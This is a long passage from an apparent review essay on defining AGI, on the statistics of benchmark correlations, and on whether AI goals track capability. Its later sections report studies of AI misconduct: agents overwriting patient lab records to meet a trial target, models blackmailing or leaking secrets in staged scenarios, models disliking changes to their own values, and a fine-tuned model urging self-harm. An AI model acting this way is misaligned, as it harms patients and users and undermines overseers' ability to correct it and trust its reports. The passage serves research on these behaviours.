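The choice of abilities also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability into smaller ones. When Fourati takes the geometric mean of the scores on these smaller abilities, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, or to 5% if the parts count equally, because GPT-5 scored zero at working out an unstated rule from feedback. The more finely we divide intelligence, the more zeros we are likely to find, and each zero sharply lowers a strict mean.

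The choice of mean doesn't affect which systems count as AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, because they reserve the name for a score of 100%. A system with full marks for every ability gets 100% by all these methods, and a system that falls short anywhere gets less than 100% by all of them. The choice does change how far away AGI seems, but it would change which systems qualify only if someone set the threshold lower. With a threshold of 80%, the system that lacks one ability altogether would be an AGI by the ordinary average but far below the threshold by the geometric mean.

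### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was a harder case for these definitions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. The society, which is linked to an academic conference and journal on AGI, compared Astra's results with many tests that researchers have proposed.

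ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize organisation, puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions in words. The system has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves and plan its actions, so the test comes closer than an exam to measuring how well a system learns. Astra used fewer actions than the median person in ARC Prize's human baseline on 96% of levels.

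Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on this test, depending on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize got the lower score with a standard harness that isn't designed for any one company's models, and the higher score with one that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next. A person playing an unfamiliar game could remember their own reasoning between moves, so the second harness seems fair for judging what the whole product can do. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

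Burnell and colleagues anticipated this difficulty. They recommend testing whole systems, including any built-in tools, because that is what people use. But they admit that the intelligence we credit to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. They suggest giving the human comparison group the same tools as the AI, which works for calculators but is harder to do with a harness that preserves a model's own reasoning.

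ARC Prize itself warns that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is not proof of AGI. Astra's scores on other tests vary widely. OpenAI reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Each score depends on how hard its test is, so the scores alone can't show that Astra is better at mathematics than at office work.

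It also matters which system did what. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The AGI Society notes that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to Astra. The proof still needed independent checking when the society wrote.

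The definitions give these verdicts on Astra:

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | A very wide range of topics and tasks | Met, as it was in their view by models in 2023 |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Plausible, but nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks |
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most economically valuable work | Not shown, because the tests cover only a sample of that work |
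| Hendrycks and colleagues | Full marks for all ten abilities | Not shown, because their published scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Burnell and colleagues | No faculty in which the system lags behind people | Unknown, because several faculties lack good tests |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Able to learn to exceed people at any task | Not shown, though ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of fast learning in games |

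The AI researcher Gary Marcus responded to Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage had devised earlier. It has ten very different tasks, and they would take success at eight or more as strong evidence of general ability. The test has the advantage that they fixed it before they saw the system.

### Facts or words

One way to tell whether two people disagree about facts or words is to ask whether any further test result would settle the matter. Suppose we knew how Astra compared with skilled adults on every cognitive task, and it beat the median on 70% of them. Someone who requires "most" tasks would call it an AGI, and someone who requires all of them wouldn't. Both would expect the same performance from Astra on any task, so they would disagree only about what "AGI" means.

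Other disagreements are factual. Two people who accept Burnell and colleagues' framework might disagree about whether Astra can learn a new job over several months and remember what it was taught. Better tests of learning and memory could show who is right.

Aguilera Briones tested how much the verdict depends on the definition by applying five families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human psychology, speed of learning and levels of capability did not, and economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One author did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 might now change the verdict on speed of learning, so new evidence can bring the verdicts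 of some definitions closer together.

Aguilera Briones doubts that they will ever fully agree. Calling something intelligent praises it as well as describing it, and evidence alone can't settle what deserves the praise. In this, "AGI" resembles "art" or "democracy", which people argue about even when they agree on the facts.

Huang's and Brockman's claims can't be tested because neither man said what would make them false. Most of the public argument over whether AGI has arrived is therefore currently about words, though the choice of words can affect contracts and regulation. Dropping the term would end that argument but would leave open whether Astra can learn a job and which of its abilities are dangerous.

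## Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together

The choice of weights for an index matters less if the abilities of AI systems rise together. To check whether they do, researchers can give many models many tests and see how the scores correlate, as psychologists do with people. The correlations are strong among the models tested so far, but their cause is less clear, and researchers can infer little from them about abilities that every current model lacks.

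### From a table of scores to a general factor

The analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule). Benchmarks use different units, so researchers usually rescale each column to have the same average and spread. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance measures how well a single number summarises the table. If every pair among p benchmarks has the same correlation r, and r isn't negative, the share is

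(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

If 12 benchmarks are uncorrelated, the first principal component accounts for only about 8% of the variance (1/12). It accounts for 54% if every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, and 82% if every pair has a correlation of 0.8.

This method takes its weights from the data, but they can still be arbitrary because they depend on which benchmarks somebody chose. If a table has five columns for mathematics and one for vision, the first component will mostly measure mathematics.

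Random scores also produce some correlations by chance. Researchers therefore often use parallel analysis, in which they generate random tables of the same size and keep only the components that are larger than their random counterparts.

Factor analysis adds an assumption about where scores come from. It divides each score into a part that depends on abilities shared by several tests and a part specific to one test:

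x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of scores, f is its hidden abilities, L records how strongly each ability affects each test, and e is the part of the scores that the abilities don't explain. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that principal component analysis in effect sets e to zero. If an unusual answer format lowers a model's score on one test, principal component analysis must treat the drop as a lack of ability, while factor analysis can assign it to e. Some factor analysts report a factor's share of the common variance rather than the total variance, so percentages from different studies aren't always comparable.

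### What a general factor would show

In human test scores, the first component typically has 40% to 60% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates this statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Psychologists have explained the pattern in several ways:

- **One real capacity.** Spearman held this view, and so did Arthur Jensen, who linked g to the speed or efficiency of the brain. A person with a more efficient brain would do better at everything.
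- **Overlapping processes.** Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small processes and that different tests share some of them. Suppose there are ten independent processes and each test uses six, chosen at random. Two tests will share 3.6 of them on average, which gives an average correlation of 0.6 even though no general ability exists.
- **Abilities that help each other.** Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities reinforce one another as they develop. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier and also helps the child follow a mathematics lesson.

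Each account predicts positive correlations, so we can't use the correlations to decide which is right. The same applies to AI models, which might have a general ability to reason or might reuse the same skills, such as following written instructions, on many tests. Training on code might also improve reasoning in other subjects.

Which explanation is correct may not matter for ranking today's models, because one number would predict most of their scores either way. It matters more for predicting scores on new tasks. If Thomson's account is right, the correlations will weaken when a task needs processes that the existing tests don't use.

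### One factor or several

Early studies of language models found different numbers of factors underlying their test scores. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and three co-authors analysed 29 models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The average correlation between tests was 0.56. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac examined 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73, with a general factor accounting for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac called it a factor of achievement because it looked more like acquired knowledge than an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

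The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis can reveal the structure of a mind only if the tests cover most of its relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and AI may need a different one.

The number of factors found also depends on the rule for counting them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, mentions a study that used a more permissive rule than parallel analysis and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

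Two 2026 analyses of scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same tests, both found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark was strongly related to it.

Zhu used a copy of the leaderboard from July 2026, in which 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Parallel analysis kept only one factor. The second component accounted for less variance than a single benchmark would on its own.

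### Newer and larger models do better at everything

Children's vocabulary correlates with their shoe size because both increase with age. Different abilities of AI models can likewise improve together because developers usually build later models with more computing power and better methods. This progress over time can hide a trade-off between the abilities.

| Model | Year | Mathematics | Vision |
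|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2023 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 2023 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 2023 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 2026 | 70 | 90 |
| 5 | 2026 | 80 | 80 |
| 6 | 2026 | 90 | 70 |

Within each year, a model that is better at mathematics is always worse at vision, so the correlation between the two abilities is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is about 0.81, and the first component, the general factor, explains 90% of the variance. Someone choosing between two models from 2026 would learn nothing about their vision from the general factor.

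Kearns tested how much of the correlation is due to model size. He used 4,395 open models and 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, which covers subjects such as logic, sarcasm and film recommendations. The average correlation between pairs of sets was 0.64. He then fitted a curve that predicted each score from the model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative. So size accounts for some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

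Kearns also argues that general factors in earlier studies largely reflected size. In his ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the common variance. In his preferred version, which includes size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. But the S-shaped curve alone gave almost the same split, so the change of curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to about 92%.

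Developers rarely publish the size of their strongest models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. About half of the variation in the leading factor is associated with release date. After the adjustment, the factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The estimate of this change is very uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. Parallel analysis still kept only one factor.

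Krakauer looked for changes over time in the general factor. His data covered 39 models, but only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks. Among those 19, the first component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after he removed the linear trend with release date. He then divided the models into periods and examined four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

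| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that AI companies first built their models in much the same way and then specialised, especially once they began to build models that reason at length before answering. But the 64% is very weak evidence for this, because with only four models and four tests, random scores would on average give a first component that explained roughly 60% of the variance.

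Krakauer's better evidence comes from all five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the first two periods. The share fell from 92% to 77%. He says general progress can't explain the fall because the models in each period came out within a few months of one another. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one only six, so general progress could have raised the correlations more in the earlier period. Models were also approaching full marks on some tests. Once most models score above 90%, the remaining differences are small and partly noise, which lowers the correlations even without any specialisation.

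Krakauer also found mostly negative correlations after removing the general factor. He interprets them as trade-offs between abilities, but most of this effect follows from the arithmetic. Removing a factor that affects all five tests about equally is much like subtracting each model's average from its scores. The remainders must then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five equally variable tests, the average correlation between remainders has to be −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative: competition mathematics with graduate-level science, and school mathematics with coding.

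The next table compares the results before and after these adjustments.

| Study | Models | Tests | Original result | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Average correlation of 0.64 | 0.48, adjusted for size |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component has 90% of total variance | 77%, adjusted for date |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor has 75% of total variance | No adjustment |
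| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First factor has 74.5% of common variance | 59.6%, adjusted for date |

These adjustments may remove too much. Zhu notes that the part of the scores that follows release date includes real progress. If a better training method improves every ability at once, abilities have risen together, and adjusting for release date hides this. The unadjusted figures are more relevant to whether future models will improve in every ability, while the adjusted figures are more relevant to whether one number can rank models released at about the same time.

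### What one number misses

Four of Zhu's benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or long tasks with software tools. Companies might use them to choose a model, so it matters whether they measure anything a general score doesn't. Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the other scores predicted about 77% of the variation, and three factors predicted about 81%.

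The improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and most of the other eight benchmarks showed a similar one. However, several factors did better than the simple average only with linear methods, which add up weighted scores, and did worse with tree-based methods, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted the economic scores more accurately.

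Zhu found only one factor by the usual rule, but several factors sometimes predicted scores better. Both can be true, because a difference between models can be too small to count as a factor and still improve a prediction slightly. Zhu's test also made prediction fairly easy, because whenever one economic benchmark was hidden, the other three were available. Zhu didn't try hiding all four at once.

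### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Older benchmarks become too easy for new models and newer benchmarks are too hard for old models, so no single test can compare models released years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index. It is similar to item response theory, a technique for comparing students who sat different exams.

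As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. It also allows for how sharply scores rise with capability. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

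Suppose s is 0.1 for two benchmarks, an easier one with a difficulty of 140 and a harder one with a difficulty of 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 73% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one. A model tested only on the easier benchmark that scored 73% would get an index of 150, and so would a model tested only on the harder one that scored 27%.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them. Although the two ratings depend on each other, a computer can find values for all the models and benchmarks together, as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

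On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 (2023) scores about 126 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives that model 167. In its *FAQ*, Epoch compares the index to an IQ score and says a value has no meaning by itself. GPT-6 Astra isn't 11% more capable than GPT-5, just as 55 °F isn't 10% hotter than 50 °F. A ten-point gain is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the formula being right.

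An index value is more informative alongside test results. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini with an index value of about 142 scored 78% on a practice mathematics competition but only 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

The formula for Epoch AI's index assumes a single scale, so the index can't be evidence that one exists. A model that was excellent at mathematics and very poor at vision would still get a single score, which would depend on how many tests of each kind it had taken. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and individual benchmarks, but it expected a strong correlation because it calculates the index from those benchmarks.

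Correlations between benchmarks are better evidence. Epoch AI found a median correlation of at least 0.68, both for pairs of benchmarks from the same category and for pairs from different categories. But its *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations will be higher for benchmarks with few results spread over a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

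Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large principal component and a second of borderline statistical significance. The author named the second "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models, and described a high score on it as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision… and also bad at math?" Agentic tasks are those in which a model takes a series of actions, often with software tools. Two models with the same index could therefore suit different users, one who needs software written and another who needs charts read. Because the second component was only borderline significant, newer models might not show the same pattern.

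### Jagged abilities

A dominant factor can coexist with jaggedness, which is very uneven performance on tasks that people would expect to be about equally difficult. This is because factor analysis compares models with one another, while jaggedness is relative to people. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a set of puzzles in text, and 10%, 20% and 30% on the same puzzles in pictures. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so one number describes how the models differ. But if people score 80% on both versions, the best model beats them by 10 points on text and trails them by 50 on pictures.

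Haznitrama and colleagues found gaps of this sort when they gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, adapted versions of three psychological tests. In the first, the model has to find the rule behind a pattern of shapes. In the second, it sorts cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. In the third, it has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that can't contain one. Each test had text and image versions.

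The best models matched or beat people on text but often did worse on images. On the box test, GPT-5 averaged about 0.63 out of 1 with images alone and 0.99 when it also received a text description that added no new information about the game. People did about equally well on both versions, and they found the pattern puzzles easier as pictures.

The models were also less consistent than we might expect from their averages. On the easier image version of the box test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. People had more trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, while the models had a full record of their moves but often failed to use it.

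Models' averages on the new tests correlated strongly with their averages on standard benchmarks (0.86). The image version of the pattern test barely correlated with the standard average (0.09), so that average may miss something about reasoning with pictures. But these correlations come from at most ten models, all from 2025, and only 11 people took the box and card tests. Some errors also came from misreading the images, which is more a problem of perception than of reasoning.

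Dhar and colleagues compare models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Models that are better at the puzzles don't always get better ratings. This is evidence against using puzzle scores to choose a chatbot. It is weaker evidence that abilities are independent, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or length.

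Jaggedness is compatible with a single ranking of models, and with a system that eventually outperforms people at everything. In the puzzle example, each model does better than the one before on both versions, and scores on the picture version could keep rising until they also passed 80%.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Some of the correlation may come from training data. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and a company that collects more or better text can improve its model in many subjects at once. Krakauer says this could produce a general factor even if the models had no general reasoning mechanism. Thomson's account would then fit the models well, and their abilities might not rise together on tasks that people seldom write about.

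The choice of benchmarks can also make abilities look more closely connected than they are. Researchers tend to choose tasks that models can attempt and that a computer can mark quickly. If every model scores zero on a task, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tasks. An important ability that no model has, such as learning a job over several months, could therefore be missing from the general factor.

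The selection of models has a similar effect. Zhu's leaderboard had 548 configurations, but only 96 had scores on every benchmark, so Zhu applies the conclusions only to those 96.

Benchmarks may also lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that they may not measure the abilities they are named after. Kearns explains that tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with tests of other abilities. If a mathematics test correlates as well with a history test as with other mathematics tests, the scores provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. The mathematics tests might mostly measure how well a model handles tests in general.

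Benchmark scores can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. A model may have seen the questions in training, the official answers may be wrong, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem may alter the score. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only about 53% had any evidence of construct validity. Averaging many benchmarks reduces errors specific to individual tests, but not errors they all share.

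### A test that could settle it

To find out whether one number can rank AI systems, researchers would need to choose the tests before seeing any results. They could start from a broad list of human abilities and kinds of work, including things that no model can do yet. They would then test models of about the same age and cost under the same conditions, and try to predict the results of a whole group of tests, such as every visual task or every task that takes more than a week, from the results of the others. A general score should predict that group almost as well as several separate scores do if one scale is enough, and much less well if abilities are largely separate.

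Even a successful prediction wouldn't show that a single capacity caused the scores. To show that, researchers would have to change one ability and see whether the others changed too. They could make several copies of a model, give each copy extra training in a different subject, and test every copy in all the subjects. For comparison, another copy would get the same amount of extra training on a general mixture of text.

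If there is one capacity and the training improves it, scores should rise in every subject. If Thomson's account applies, they should rise mainly on tests that use the same processes as the new material. If abilities help each other, the gains should start in one subject and spread as training continues. Scores might also fall in other subjects, which would suggest a trade-off that the general factor had hidden. None of these studies ran such an experiment. They compared finished models that differed in size, age and training data.

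## Whether the goals of trained models vary independently of capability

The possibility version of the orthogonality thesis needs only one example of each combination of goal and intelligence, so no trend among today's models could refute it. Experiments can test the practical version, which predicts little link between capability and goals in the AI systems people build. If goals reliably improved or worsened as capability increased, the practical version would be false.

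### What stands in for a goal

Unlike the system in the factory example, a language model has no utility function from which engineers could read its goal. Developers train a network to predict text by people with many different aims, then train it further to behave like a helpful assistant. The resulting model may act honestly in one conversation and dishonestly in the next, so it is unclear whether it has a final goal.

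To study a model's goals, researchers ask which outcomes it prefers, watch what it chooses when it can answer freely, or put it in a staged situation where breaking a rule would help it succeed. Two ways of asking can give different answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. But Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred its values from many choices and found that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

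### Preferences become more consistent

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and had them pick one from each pair. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, because a model may tend to pick whichever comes first.

They then looked for utilities that would predict these choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

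Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both spreads are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time. If x's average rises to 3, the figure is about 98%. When no set of utilities fits well, the model's choices don't amount to a consistent ranking.

The fit improved as models became more capable. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, like the earlier example of tea, coffee and juice. A model that chose by flipping coins would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models did so in less than 1%. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

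These results fit Taylor's prediction that intelligence makes preferences more consistent. Part of the trend may also arise because a weak model that doesn't follow the question, or always answers "A", will look indifferent or confused whatever it would otherwise prefer. And consistency doesn't make a goal good, since a paperclip maximiser would pass all these tests.

More capable models had more similar preferences, and this finding bears most directly on the practical version. If goals varied freely, strong models should differ from one another as much as weak ones do. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data, in which case intelligence may not be the cause. Random noise in the weak models' answers would also make their preferences look less alike than they are.

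The preferences didn't all move in a direction that people would welcome:

| Preference | Trend as models become more capable |
|---|---|
| Gaining power without coercion | Moderately strong throughout, with no clear trend |
| Gaining power through coercion | Weaker, though some capable models are exceptions |
| Accepting changes to its own values | Weaker |

The last trend recalls Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to protect its goals. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by describing futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and checking whether the model disliked larger reversals more. They don't claim that current models actively resist retraining. A model with nearly random preferences can't show much dislike of reversing them, so some of this trend may come from preferences becoming more consistent.

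### Errors on hard tasks don't

A model can rank outcomes consistently and still act erratically during a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 13, so its average squared error is 9, all of it from bias. Another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average squared error is also 9, but its average answer is right, so all the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

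They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about risky AI behaviour. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also held between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. This is compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' results, because the models in that study chose between two short descriptions, which is an easy task that takes one step.

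A model can become more reliable even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If a larger model cuts squared bias from 16 to 1 and variance from 4 to 1, total error falls from 20 to 2, while variance's share of it rises from 20% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their experiments are good evidence that current models don't behave consistently on long, difficult tasks. They are weaker evidence about misaligned goals, because nearly all the tasks had a known right answer, and a wrong answer in chemistry tells us little about a model's goals. Hägele and colleagues also think that their tasks specified the intended objective well. They expect bias, meaning consistent error, to dominate if developers train a capable model towards the wrong objective, which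 is the case that worries Bostrom.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, also looked for a link by correlating capability with scores on safety tests across 26 chat models. They used the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks as a capability score, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their rankings on many safety tests. In the table, a positive number means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

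| Test | What counts as a safe result | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful acts in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

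The positive correlations come from tests of knowledge. A capable model does well on ETHICS for much the same reason that it does well on a law exam. Dung's distinction between answering moral questions correctly and being motivated by the answers applies here. More capable models did worse on the three tests of behaviour in the table, although MACHIAVELLI scores differed little between models.

Ren and colleagues found almost the same correlation for sycophancy among base models (−0.66) as among chat models. Base models haven't been trained to please users, so that training seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. But a base model needn't have the goal of pleasing the user either. A model that is good at predicting text will learn that people's stated opinions tend to match what comes next in a document.

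Ren and colleagues' models are now old, and later studies have found weaker links. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' ratings from users and their tendency to avoid misusing dangerous abilities. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) claims that the link can even reverse with model size, since better reasoning goes with less truthfulness below a critical size and more truthfulness above it.

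Safe behaviours also don't rise and fall together the way abilities do. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used Ren and colleagues' data to compare nine safety tests that don't simply track capability. Apart from the three jailbreak tests, many of them barely correlated with one another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that, among 56 benchmarks, tests of the same ability ranked models in similar orders, but tests of the same safety concept often didn't. So "good goals" may be even less of a single scale than intelligence is, and we have to consider each kind of behaviour separately.

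### Breaking rules to succeed

Tests that let a model act come closer to what people worry about. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which the honest result falls short of a target. In one, an AI agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial. Only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify, and the agent has permission to edit the records. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' laboratory results were probably typing errors, and overwrote them all.

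In the benchmark's updated results for 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Both were among their developers' strongest models, so capability does not easily explain the difference. Size had no consistent effect either. The larger of OpenAI's two open models broke rules more often than the smaller one (36.2% against 28.8%), while the larger of two Qwen models broke them less often (28.8% against 43.8%).

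Newer, more capable models also did not reliably behave better than their predecessors in the nine product families that Li, Fung and colleagues compared. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four. Only two of these changes were clearly larger than chance would produce. The rate rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.1 to 21.2% for GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% for Grok 4.1 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

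Ignorance doesn't explain most of the violations. When the researchers later showed models their own runs, seven of the eleven that had broken rules judged at least 82% of those runs unethical. But the violations don't seem to come from one fixed goal. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and in only 4.5% when preparing a grant application, a nearly identical task. AI models did all the scoring without human checks. The 40 scenarios were invented, so the results don't measure how often such violations happen in real use.

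*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the link with capability more directly. It measured capability by averaging each model's scores on two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and then gave the model fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone or leak secrets. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more capable ones avoided blackmail and leaking less often (a correlation of −0.44). Adding 19 more models weakened the correlation to −0.16, and among the new models alone it was 0.07.

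The original result may partly reflect which models Wang and colleagues happened to test, though the data are also compatible with no real change. They had already seen that a small sample can be misleading, since the correlation between two of their safety tests was −0.64 among seven models and 0.02 among 18.

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training. In these comparisons, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaking was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged −0.14. Models from different developers behaved differently even when their capability scores were similar. These results suggest that who trains a model affects its behavior more than its capability does, though chance could account for some of the pattern because each developer had only a few models.

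In tests of this kind, inability can also look like good intentions. Wang and colleagues point out that one popular benchmark, AgentHarm, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. A weak model can therefore score better than a stronger model with the same inclinations because it fails more often.

### What narrow training does to other behaviour

Comparing finished models can't show what caused their differences. Fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers continue a model's training on a small set of examples, come closer. In the best-known one, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws that nobody had asked for. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make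 quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It didn't appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. Insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause the effect, so the apparent intention behind it probably mattered.

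Training a model to write bad code changed many of its values together, which counts against the idea that developers can mix goals freely. If the values were independent, only one would have changed. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports one proposed explanation, that general misalignment is a more stable solution for the network than bad behaviour confined to one task, and that it fits the training examples better. A model that sabotages code and is otherwise kind may be possible but hard to produce by training.

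But this is a link between one value and another, while the practical version concerns the link between values and capability. If the fine-tuned model kept its abilities, a little extra training changed much of its behaviour without changing its intelligence, which would support the practical version.

It is hard to establish whether the models kept their abilities. Researchers usually have an AI judge rate each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and they count an answer as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish, but a model that has only become worse at medicine can still give fluent, dangerous advice, which could be counted as misaligned.

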